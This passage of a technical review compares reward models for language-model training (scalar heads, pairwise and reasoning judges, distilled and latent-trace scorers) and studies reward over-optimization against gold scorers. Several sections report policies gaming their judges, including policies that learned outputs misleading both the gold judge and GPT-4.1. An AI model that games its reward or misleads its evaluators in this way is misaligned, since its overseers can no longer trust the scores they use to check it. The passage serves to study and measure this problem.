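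During policy training, the judge compares every pair in a group of four answers once. Each verdict becomes a difference d_ij, which is positive if answer i beats answer j, and d_ji is its negative. A graded verdict supplies the size of the difference directly. For the other version, Hong and colleagues divide 1 by the length of the trace, on the assumption that the judge thinks longer about close calls. A verdict after 500 tokens therefore counts four times as much as one after 2,000. The advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is

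A_i = Σ_j d_ij / √( G / (2(G − 1)) × Σ d² )

where the last sum runs over all the differences in both directions. (The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.) Suppose four answers beat one another in a consistent order and every win counts as 1. The differences for the best answer sum to 3, and the root is √8, so the advantages are +1.06, +0.35, −0.35 and −1.06.

If the differences come from a scalar model, so that d_ij = r_i − r_j, the pairwise formula gives exactly GRPO's usual advantage. Switching to it would therefore not have helped the scalar baseline, and any gain must come from the verdicts or from how the method weights them.

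Hong and colleagues trained policies on 3,000 prompts and tested them on AlpacaEval2, this time with GPT-4 as the judge. The short-reasoning judges in the table learned from written explanations of a few hundred tokens or fewer and used four votes per comparison.

| Reward | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 31.1% | 2,296 |
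| Scalar model | 27.5% | 33.1% | 2,300 |
| Short reasoning, human-written examples | 31.9% | 40.3% | 2,430 |
| Short reasoning, model-written examples | 31.7% | 41.1% | 2,408 |
| Long reasoning, names the better answer | 31.6% | 47.2% | 2,838 |
| Long reasoning, graded verdicts | 31.9% | 42.7% | 2,574 |

The policies trained with the four judges all beat the policy trained with the scalar model by more than 4 points after the adjustment for length. One of them had the highest raw win rate, 47.2%, but its answers were 23% longer than those of the policy trained with the scalar model, and the adjustment removes its lead over the other three.

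Long reasoning made the judge much more accurate on RM-Bench (75.1, against about 68 for the short-reasoning judges), but this didn't lead to a better policy. Hong and colleagues point out that the two kinds of judge were almost equally accurate on data like the training prompts, at 65.0% and 64.4%. Graded verdicts gave no clear benefit over naming the better answer, though the graded judge learned from 4,000 examples and the other from 6,000.

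The scalar model also had only a few thousand training pairs, far fewer than most public scalar models. Hong and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry training as sensitive to the amount of data, and their scalar model was already less accurate than the long-reasoning judge on pairs from the same source as its training data (75.6% against 81.5%). The 4-point gap may therefore reflect how well each kind of model learns from a small dataset as much as how well its scores work as rewards.

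## Which scores hold up when a policy is optimized against them?

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, but training a policy against it changes the policy's answers. As the policy moves away from its starting point, it can produce answers that score well but aren't good. A single win rate at the end of a run doesn't show when this begins, so researchers rate the policy's answers throughout training with a second, more trusted scorer and look for the point where the two scores diverge.

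### The proxy and the gold scorer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold scorer, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. All of these models had scalar heads. The team optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and rated the results with the gold scorer.

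They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimized policy writes. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starts at zero, the gold score R follows these formulas:

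best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the curves and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

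Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that the gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at a given KL from the original policy.

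Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain why the gold score falls, because such noise never makes further optimization harmful, as Gui and colleagues also showed for best-of-n. If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in the proxy score is, on average, a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall must come from either a different kind of noise or a different kind of error, such as a reward model badly misjudging unfamiliar answers.

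### How much optimization can the data support?

The original study didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. The best achievable gain is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among answers. The factor p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, so it reflects how far comparisons on one prompt help with another.

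The formula comes from a selection problem. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. The KL budget also limits how selective the policy can be, and the tighter of the two limits applies. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

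More data helps slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained scalar proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain at the best n, and about 95–96% with a third of the labels randomly changed. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M, so the results support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

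The experiment used samples from a fixed model and, in one version, reweighted them to imitate reinforcement learning. Whether the law holds for a policy in training or for human preferences is still unknown. The law may also not apply to judges, since every proxy in both studies had a scalar head.

### Scalar heads against token probabilities

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared scalar reward models with generative ones that do not reason before judging. Both were Llama models trained on the same preferences, but the scalar models had a scalar head and the generative models were trained to name the better of two answers. A generative model's score for an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer beating a reference answer, averaged over both orders of presentation. At 8 billion parameters, the scalar model was more accurate on test pairs from the same source as the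 training data (69.3% against 66.8%), but the generative model was more accurate on RewardBench (80.0% against 74.1%).

The team then had each reward model choose among up to 244 answers, and rated the choices with a gold scorer trained on other preference data. The scalar models' choices were rated highly by a scorer trained on data from the models' own source, but less highly by the gold scorer. Above a KL of about 3, or roughly 54 samples, the gold score fell for both kinds of model. In reinforcement learning, the gold score began to fall early in training while the proxy score kept rising. Replacing the scalar head with a token probability evidently did not prevent over-optimization.

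A third model, GRAM itself, also used a token probability, but its gold score kept rising in reinforcement learning and held up in best-of-n. Its training differed in two ways. It first learned to write pairs of answers to prompts, which needs no preference labels. It then learned from the labels with label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. If z is the gap between the raw scores of the two verdict tokens, the loss becomes

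−log σ(z) + 0.1z

where σ is again the sigmoid function. This loss is lowest when the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.90, at a gap of 2.2. Without the second term, the loss would keep rewarding a wider gap. Smoothing alone raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench accuracy by only 0.7 points, while both changes together raised it by 5.1, so the first stage probably did most of the work. The plain judge and GRAM have the same score format, and neither reasons. Their different behaviour under optimization must come from training.

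### Reasoning judges trained on a gold judge's traces

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of reasoning judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). Their gold judge, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, rated answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its ratings to train smaller judges based on Qwen3.

The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output the rating directly. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion parameters and first learned, through distillation, to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning traces and ratings. They then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that fell with the square of the rating error. Reinforcement learning mainly taught them to finish their traces properly.

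Each judge then supplied the reward for policies based on three small chat models. The team trained each policy with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using eight answers per prompt. The reward was the expected rating, whether or not the judge had reasoned. A full run took about 120 hours, and a reasoning judge needed as many computers as the policy.

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning over-optimized. Most reached the maximum rating of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell sharply. Larger judges delayed this decline and raised the peak gold score, as larger proxies had done for Gao and colleagues, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

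Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also approached the maximum rating, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score still peaked and then fell, though the peak was higher and the fall less severe than without reasoning.

The table compares these results with the judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Trace lengths are in tokens.

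| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | falls sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria by the gold judge | 89.7 | falls sharply |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | falls |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | falls |
| 8B, distilled from short traces (43) | 79.9 | falls |
| 8B, distilled from medium traces (200) | 86.0 | better than with short traces, worse than with long |
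| 8B, distilled from long traces (982) | 89.3 | keeps rising |
| 4B, distilled from long traces | 85.9 | keeps rising |

Agreement with the gold judge on the test set poorly predicted training results. The judge with the highest agreement used criteria written for each prompt, and the policy trained against it over-optimized. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less often, but its policy's gold score kept rising. Two 8-billion-parameter judges had the same agreement of 86.0, but the one distilled from medium-length traces generally produced better policies than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

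The judge therefore had to learn from the gold judge's own traces as well as reason, and long traces worked better than short ones. Liu and colleagues found the same contrast with judges that compared answers in pairs, although they tested only one policy model because training took about six times as long.

The study did not include a scalar head, so its results don't show whether an expected rating is safer to optimize than a scalar score. In the main experiment, both kinds of judge supplied expected ratings on the same scale, so the readout can't explain why one group did better. The judges differed in their reasoning and in the training that taught it.

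### What a rising gold score proves

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies' high gold scores came from outputs that misled the gold judge, and that similar outputs also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark.

A rising gold score can reflect errors that both judges share rather than better answers. Suppose an answer deserves a 2. If the small judge, which supplies the training reward, gives it a 9 and the gold judge gives it a 2, training pushes the policy towards such answers and the gold score falls. If both judges give it a 9, training pushes the policy just as hard towards bad answers, but the gold score rises. Distillation makes the second case more likely, because a judge that learns to reproduce another model's reasoning may also learn its errors.

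A falling gold score is still good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one shows only that the policy hasn't found a weakness in the small judge that the gold judge lacks. The slow gains in the first several hundred steps may include real improvement, but confirming that would require human ratings of the policies from that period. For now, the experiment shows that distilled reasoning judges stay closer to their gold judge when a policy is optimized against them, but not that they are robust.

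### The opposite result in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) reported nearly the reverse in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict and were trained to imitate labels, while others reasoned first and were trained by GRPO with a reward for the correct verdict. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge that also gives only a verdict. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

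They then trained policies by online DPO. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The policy learns nothing from a pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size, but the judges without reasoning led to policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap was 126 Elo points, or winning about 67% of comparisons. The gap exceeded its margin of error in five of the eight settings, although those margins don't account for chance variation between training runs.

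The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The earlier policy would have won about 85% of comparisons with the later one, based on their gold ratings.

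More judge training could lead to a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of training. The version with 79.2% accuracy led to a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point didn't help in the range they tested. With a judge that gave only verdicts, the loosest constraint led to a peak gold rating of 1,122 and the tightest to one of about 380.

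Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when trained by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues' were. The creative-writing study had no judge distilled from the gold judge's reasoning traces, because its gold judge produces none.

The kind of gold judge may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasons, and the best small judges were those that had learned to reason as it does. Raychev and colleagues used one that doesn't reason, and the best small judges were usually those that gave a verdict directly. In both cases, the best small judges produced the same kind of output as the gold judge and had learned it by imitation. Part of their advantage could therefore come from sharing its preferences rather than from recognizing better answers.

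A small check by Raychev and colleagues is consistent with this. In two settings, a different judge, also from the Qwen3 family, compared the best outputs from policies trained with and without judge reasoning. It chose the outputs from policies trained without judge reasoning in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show a difference. Outputs with high gold ratings could also be monotonous. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained without judge reasoning opened with the same line.

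### Scalar heads against reasoning judges

The comparison that would matter most here would train a scalar head and a reasoning judge from the same base model on the same preference data, then optimize a policy against each for a long time while tracking both policies with an independent gold scorer. No published study appears to have done this. The *RRC* experiments trained both kinds of reward model on the same preferences but measured the policies by benchmark win rates rather than a gold score tracked during training, so they can show which reward led to a better policy but not which would have failed first.

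The closest evidence on selection comes from *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025). Its reasoning judge and several other reward models chose among answers to questions with checkable solutions, so the answer key served as the gold standard. On a set of programming problems, the choices of Skywork-Reward, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, became clearly worse as the number of samples grew, while the reasoning judge's did not. A small scalar verifier had shown a similar weakness in competition mathematics when choosing among many samples.

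Reasoning is only one of several possible causes. The judge was trained on a million labelled pairs with machine-written explanations and then on 1.5 million pairs without labels. It also compared answers directly, while the scalar model scored them one at a time. Best-of-n is also a milder test than reinforcement learning, because it can only select from answers that the original policy already generates.

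### Could a coarse score be safer?

A coarse score might limit over-optimization by leaving the policy fewer small errors to exploit. No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying only the coarseness of a judge's score and tracking the gold score during training.

Suppose a judge's expected rating rises from 7.2 to 7.4 when an answer becomes longer but no better. If the reward is the expected rating, the policy learns to write longer answers. If the judge instead always outputs its most likely rating, and that stays at 7, the reward doesn't change, so a policy that would have exploited the error through many small changes gets no extra reward for the first one.

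Coarse ratings protect less against a bias towards length if the judge samples them. Sampled ratings average out to the expected rating, so over many updates they reward length just as the expected rating would, but with more noise. Even without sampling, an answer close to the boundary between two ratings can gain a full point from a trivial change. Coarse ratings also hide small real improvements, so the policy may learn less of what its developers want.

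Small errors may not cause most of the damage. In the noise model of Gao and colleagues, small random errors reduce the gain but don't reverse it. The gold score more likely falls because the reward model badly overrates some type of answer. Rounding doesn't protect against this, because an answer that deserves a 2 but is rated 8.8 still gets a 9.

Experiments show that coarse verdicts are not safe by themselves. Raychev and colleagues used judges that chose between two stories, the coarsest possible judgement, and gold ratings fell with both kinds of judge. Rewards built from lists of criteria can also fail. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a scientific experiment in the same paper, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Neither study compared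 a coarse score with a finer one from the same judge, so coarseness might still have slowed the decline.

Ties at the top of the scale could also help. When all eight answers in a group get a 9, GRPO gets no learning signal from that prompt. With expected ratings, it would turn a gap between 8.97 and 8.99 into a full-strength update. But a policy may reach the top of the scale by exploiting the judge, and then the ties would come too late to prevent the exploitation.

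Developers can also reduce the influence of small score differences without making the score coarser. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more even. With T = 1, scores of 2.07 and 2.00 give almost even odds, while scores of 5 and 2 favour the first answer by about 20 to 1. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that soft best-of-n reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy is poor. But it also makes selection less strict overall, as a smaller n would, so the benefit may come from weaker optimization rather than from ignoring small gaps.

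## Can a judge reason first and still give a fine-grained score?

Reasoning often improves a judge's verdict, but a single reasoning trace can leave nearly all the probability on one rating. *RRC* gets finer rewards from such a judge by counting wins in direct comparisons. Other methods change how the score is produced by combining several traces, reading the score from somewhere other than the written rating, or skipping the reasoning when scoring.

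### Adding the scores of several traces

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge. It reads all the answers to a prompt together, writes criteria that suit the prompt, critiques the answers and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Sampling several reasoning traces and adding up each answer's scores gives a finer scale. One trace allows 10 different scores, 8 traces allow 73 totals (from 8 to 80), and 32 traces allow 289.

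Summing scores across traces allows more possible totals, but these help only if the scores vary between traces in an informative way. If Answer A gets an 8 in all eight traces while Answer B gets an 8 in six and a 9 in two, B wins by 66 to 64. If every trace gives both answers an 8, the totals still tie.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of benchmark questions. In the last column, a second reward model with a scalar head predicts which traces are reliable, and only the half it rates higher count.

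| Traces | All scores added | Better half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight traces, but the low starting point makes that gain look larger. A single trace with greedy decoding scored 69.9, only 0.7 points below eight sampled traces.

Finer totals also explain only part of the improvement, and discarding bad traces evidently mattered at least as much. When the second reward model kept only the best of 32 traces, accuracy was 71.5, higher than when the scores from all 32 were added together, even though a single trace can give only ten different scores.

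On PPE Correctness, which has checkable answers, the judge reached 60.4 with 32 traces and 63.2 with the filter. A scalar model trained on compatible data from the same base model reached 66.7 in a single pass. Sampling more traces may not separate close answers. In the earlier example of two answers whose average ratings differed by 0.1, the better one came out ahead only 84% of the time with 49 traces per answer.

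Running eight traces in parallel adds little waiting time but takes eight times as much computation. Liu and colleagues consider the computation that generative reward models require an obstacle to using them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and they did not train a policy with theirs.

### Reading the expected rating after the trace

The expected rating gives a continuous score from one trace, but it adds little information beyond the final rating if the trace has already determined the verdict. If a trace leaves a probability of 0.99 on a rating of 4 and 0.01 on a rating of 3, the expected rating is 3.99, even if half of the judge's other traces would have ended at 3.

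The small differences that remain can still rank the answers, though they may depend more on the wording of the reasoning trace than on the answers' quality. For instance, GPT-4o's expected ratings were worse at breaking ties after reasoning than without it.

*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* tries to restore the spread through training. Its 1.5-billion-parameter judge evaluates proposed steps in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The judge writes a critique, then rates the step from 1 to 5 on logic, fit with the current state of the proof, and clarity.

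Human annotators gave fractional ratings, and the training loss includes the squared difference between their rating and the judge's expected rating. If the human rating is 3.6, a judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a squared error of 0.16, while one that puts 0.4 on 3 and 0.6 on 4 has no error. The ordinary language-modelling loss instead favours putting all the probability on 4, because the example text contains the rounded rating. The paper does not report how spread out the probabilities were after training.

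The judge correctly ordered 84.6% of pairs of correct and flawed proposals, compared with 81.2% for a scalar model that wrote no critique and 78.5% for a judge trained only on the text, whose scores were taken from its written ratings. The test set had only 400 records, so the lead over the scalar model could be due to chance. The judge with written ratings differs in both loss and readout, so the effect of the readout alone is unknown.

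When the team sampled critiques at a higher temperature, different critiques sometimes led to different scores. The team therefore uses greedy decoding, which makes the score repeatable, though other possible traces could still lead to different scores. It left averaging over critiques and testing in reinforcement learning for later work. Elsewhere, the judges distilled from gpt-oss-120b supplied rewards as expected ratings computed after a reasoning trace, and the gold scores of the policies trained with them kept rising.

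### Putting a scalar head after the reasoning

A scalar head can also take a critique as input along with the answer. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained such models, called CLoud, from Llama 3 in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. They first trained the models to imitate critiques by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They then had the models write their own critiques of the training answers, and used these to train a scalar head with the Bradley-Terry loss.

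RewardBench accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of ordinary scalar models at 8 billion parameters and 5.8 points higher at 70 billion. Best-of-16 win rates rose less, by 1.8 and 0.9 points. RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.6 and 3.0 points when the head was trained on the larger model's critiques instead of the reward model's own, because the head then had to score with critiques unlike those it had learned from.

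Sampling more critiques helped little. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores over up to 16 critiques, which helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.7 points, and did not improve best-of-n. In a CLoud model that Liu and colleagues built themselves, sampling eight critiques raised average accuracy from 68.5 to 68.8. The scores hardly varied even though the critiques varied a lot.

That stability could mean that one critique is enough, or that the critique has little effect on the head's score. The second explanation is plausible for the replication, because its CLoud model was barely more accurate than an ordinary scalar model (68.7 against 68.6). But the replication used separate models to write critiques and to score, so the same explanation may not apply to the original models.

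Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained a reward model without critiques from a larger model. Their model generates critiques, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model then learns to write critiques and predict scores together. Neither this method nor CLoud directly rewards a critique for making the score more accurate.

### Training the trace to improve the score

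*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does reward the trace for this. Its method, LatentRM, uses two models with 4 billion parameters each. The generator reads a prompt and all its answers, then writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer and a score from 0.0 to 10.0. The second model starts as a copy of the generator but has a scalar head. It reads the same text and outputs a real number for each answer at the position just before the written score.

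The method needs a measure of how well these numbers predict a human ranking. For a ranking y of k answers, given the input x and a trace z, it uses the Plackett-Luce model:

p(y | x, z) = Π_i exp(s_i) / Σ_{j ≥ i} exp(s_j)

Here s_1 is the score of the answer people ranked first, s_2 the score of the next one, and so on. The formula models ranking as picking the best answer, removing it, and repeating with the rest. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first answer is picked first with probability 0.67 and the second is picked next with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. With two answers, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

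Because the generator could write many different traces, the ideal objective is the log of the average probability over all of them, log E_z[p(y | x, z)]. That is hard to optimize directly, so Lee and colleagues maximize a lower bound, the average of the logs:

E_z[log p(y | x, z)]

Suppose people prefer Answer A, and two equally likely traces give that preference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The log of the average probability is log 0.70, or −0.36, while the average of the logs, which is the bound, is −0.40. These are equal only if every trace gives the same probability. The bound therefore favours traces that agree, which suits a user who will sample only one. It also applies a proper scoring rule to each trace, as PRDO does with the Brier score.

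Each training step updates both models. The generator writes eight traces for a prompt, and the scalar model is trained to assign the human ranking a higher probability given each trace. A trace's reward is the log-probability of that ranking given the trace, and its advantage is that reward minus the average reward for the prompt's eight traces.

For example, suppose three traces lead to gaps of 2, 0.5 and −1 between the preferred answer and the other one. Their rewards are −0.13, −0.47 and −1.31, and their advantages are +0.51, +0.16 and −0.68. A +1/−1 reward would treat the first two traces alike, since both rank the preferred answer higher. LatentRM rewards the first more because its gap is larger. The generator gets no reward for making its own written scores correct.

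The table compares LatentRM with three other reward models built from the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same data. The hybrid has the same two parts as LatentRM, but its generator is rewarded for ranking answers correctly with its written scores. The last column shows the length-adjusted win rate of the policy trained with LatentRM against the policy trained with each of the others.

| Reward model | Rank correlation on held-out data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | LatentRM policy's win rate against it |
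|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 | 58.5% |
| Generative, written scores | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 51.5% |
| Hybrid | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 52.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 | |

Adding a scalar head after the trace accounts for most of the improvement over written scores on two of the three tests. Rewarding the trace for helping the head adds only 0.2 to 1.1 points on the benchmarks, and each result comes from a single training run.

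Lee and colleagues also compared the scalar head with the written scores on the same text, and the scalar head ranked answers much better. The model's internal state after a trace can evidently hold information that the written score leaves out. When the written scores ranked the worst answer above the best, LatentRM's scalar head often corrected the mistake, and did so more often than the hybrid's scalar head.

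The advantage over written scores nearly disappeared in reinforcement learning. The team trained policies for 100 steps of GRPO and compared them on 200 prompts from each of five datasets, with another language model as the judge. With about 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so LatentRM's leads over the generative and hybrid models could be due to chance. Its lead over the scalar model is clearer. LatentRM's policy also beat the untrained policy, but its win rate of 56.9% was lower than its win rate against the scalar model's policy. This suggests that the scalar reward may have made the policy worse.

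LatentRM scored 55.4 on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, against 64.1 for the scalar model, and it ranked answers to safety prompts less accurately than either the scalar model or the hybrid. Lee and colleagues suggest that it did worse on safety because general chat and mathematics made up 70% of the training data. LatentRM also needs one trace of up to 8,192 tokens and a pass through the second model to score a set of answers.

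### Distilling the reasoning into a one-token score

A reasoning judge can also teach a faster model that doesn't reason. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for generated images. A 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons about an image and then gives a probability distribution over ratings. A 9-billion-parameter student sees the same image and prompt but not the reasoning, and learns to reproduce that distribution with a single output token. The student's score is the expected rating.

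In principle, this can undo sharpening. If the teacher generates different traces for the same answer, the student has no access to the trace behind each target, so its loss is lowest when it predicts the average of the resulting distributions. For Answer B to Tim's problem, a perfect student would directly output the average over traces, 0.26. Jin and colleagues did not test whether their student matches this average.

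The teacher's own training also preserved finer scores. It rewarded the teacher when its expected rating for an image was close to the human rating, and when the difference between its expected ratings for two images was close to the human difference. With all other settings unchanged, computing the rewards from expected ratings made the teacher more accurate than computing them from its written ratings.

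| Model | Image pairs ordered correctly | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher, reasons first | 89.6% | not reported |
| 9B student, distilled scores | 88.6% | 1 |
| 9B, trained to reason with the teacher's method | 84.0% | about 750 |
| 9B, learned to reason from the teacher | 83.1% | about 750 |
| 9B, trained directly on human ratings | 74.6% | 1 |

The student was more accurate than reasoning models of its own size. Part of its advantage comes from having a larger teacher, and the team did not distil a teacher that rates without reasoning. But a 27B model trained directly on human ratings reached only 81.4%, so distilling it would probably not have produced as good a student.

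Jin and colleagues then used the student to train an image generator. Because the student's score is a smooth function of the image, they could calculate how small changes to the image would affect the score and adjust the generator accordingly, which is impossible with a sampled written rating. In blind comparisons on 400 prompts, people judged the trained generator's images better than the original's more often than worse, by a margin of 41.3 percentage points. These human judgments are strong evidence that the score is useful for training. However, the comparison didn't include a generator trained with a different reward model, so it doesn't show whether distillation gave a better reward than an ordinary scalar head would have.

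Distillation may transfer poorly to tasks where the verdict depends on intermediate steps, because it can't help if the model can't do the necessary work in one pass. A model may learn to recognize a six-fingered hand without reasoning first, but models failed on the shell-game videos when they gave a verdict directly, and succeeded only after working out the object's position after each swap.

### Reasoning only when a quick verdict is uncertain

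*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reasoning only for difficult pairs. The judge sees two answers and first gives a probability that A is better, using only the next token. This probability serves as a scalar score, although the model has no scalar head. If the judge is uncertain, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the judge reason before giving a final verdict.

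The judge reasons only if two measures are both below thresholds set on correctly judged training pairs. The first is the difference between the probabilities of the tokens A and B, and the second falls as more probability goes to other tokens.

| 8B judge | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Always quick | 77.6 |
| Always reasons | 84.2 |
| Reasons when uncertain | 84.3 |

The selective version used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning about every pair and took 27% less time, about 19 seconds per pair instead of 26. The saving is modest because the judge still reasoned through 61% of the pairs. The token saving also depended on the questions, at 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on the harder JudgeBench.

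The method can't correct confident mistakes, but these were rare. The judge was wrong on about 4% of the pairs it decided quickly, and reasoning would have corrected fewer than a third of those mistakes. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the quick verdict in 26% of pairs but replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in another 18%. A better way of choosing between quick and reasoned verdicts could therefore raise accuracy as well as save time.

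Reasoning may not be necessary for this level of accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, averaged 83.2 on the three benchmarks. But it was trained on about 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 pairs.

The method does little to make scores more fine-grained, because it keeps a graded probability for clear cases, where a rough verdict would do, and uses reasoning for close ones, where fine distinctions matter most. A quick probability of 0.97 and a verdict reached after reasoning are also on different scales, so a developer would have to calibrate them before using both as rewards. Ranking many answers requires many comparisons, and Wu and colleagues leave scoring single answers to future work.

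### Cost, resolution and evidence

Where no one has tested best-of-n, the selection column gives accuracy on pairs instead. None of these experiments reports how often answers to the same prompt tie, so the resolution column describes how fine a score each method makes possible.

| Method | Judge calls | Resolution | Evidence in selection | Evidence in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add scores from k traces | k traces, each covering all answers to a prompt | 9k + 1 possible totals on a 1–10 scale | 2.7 points more accurate with 8 sampled traces than with 1, on benchmarks that include some best-of-n | No policy trained with DeepSeek-GRM |
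| Expected rating after the trace | 1 trace per answer | Continuous, but nearly a whole number if the trace settles the rating | 84.6% of pairs of proof steps, against 78.5% for written ratings | Gold scores kept rising with judges distilled from gpt-oss-120b, but the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge |
| Scalar head after the trace | CLoud: 1 critique per answer; LatentRM: 1 trace for all answers; both add a scoring pass | Real number | CLoud gained 0.9–1.8 points in best-of-16 | LatentRM's policy beat the scalar model's in 58.5% of comparisons and roughly tied with the other two |
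| Distilled score | 1 output token per image for each quality rated | Continuous expected rating | 88.6% of image pairs, against 89.6% for the teacher | People preferred the trained generator's images by a net 41.3 points |
| Reason only when uncertain | 1 quick verdict per pair, plus a trace for about 61% of pairs | Probability for clear pairs, verdict for the rest | 84.3 on pairwise benchmarks, with no best-of-n test | None |
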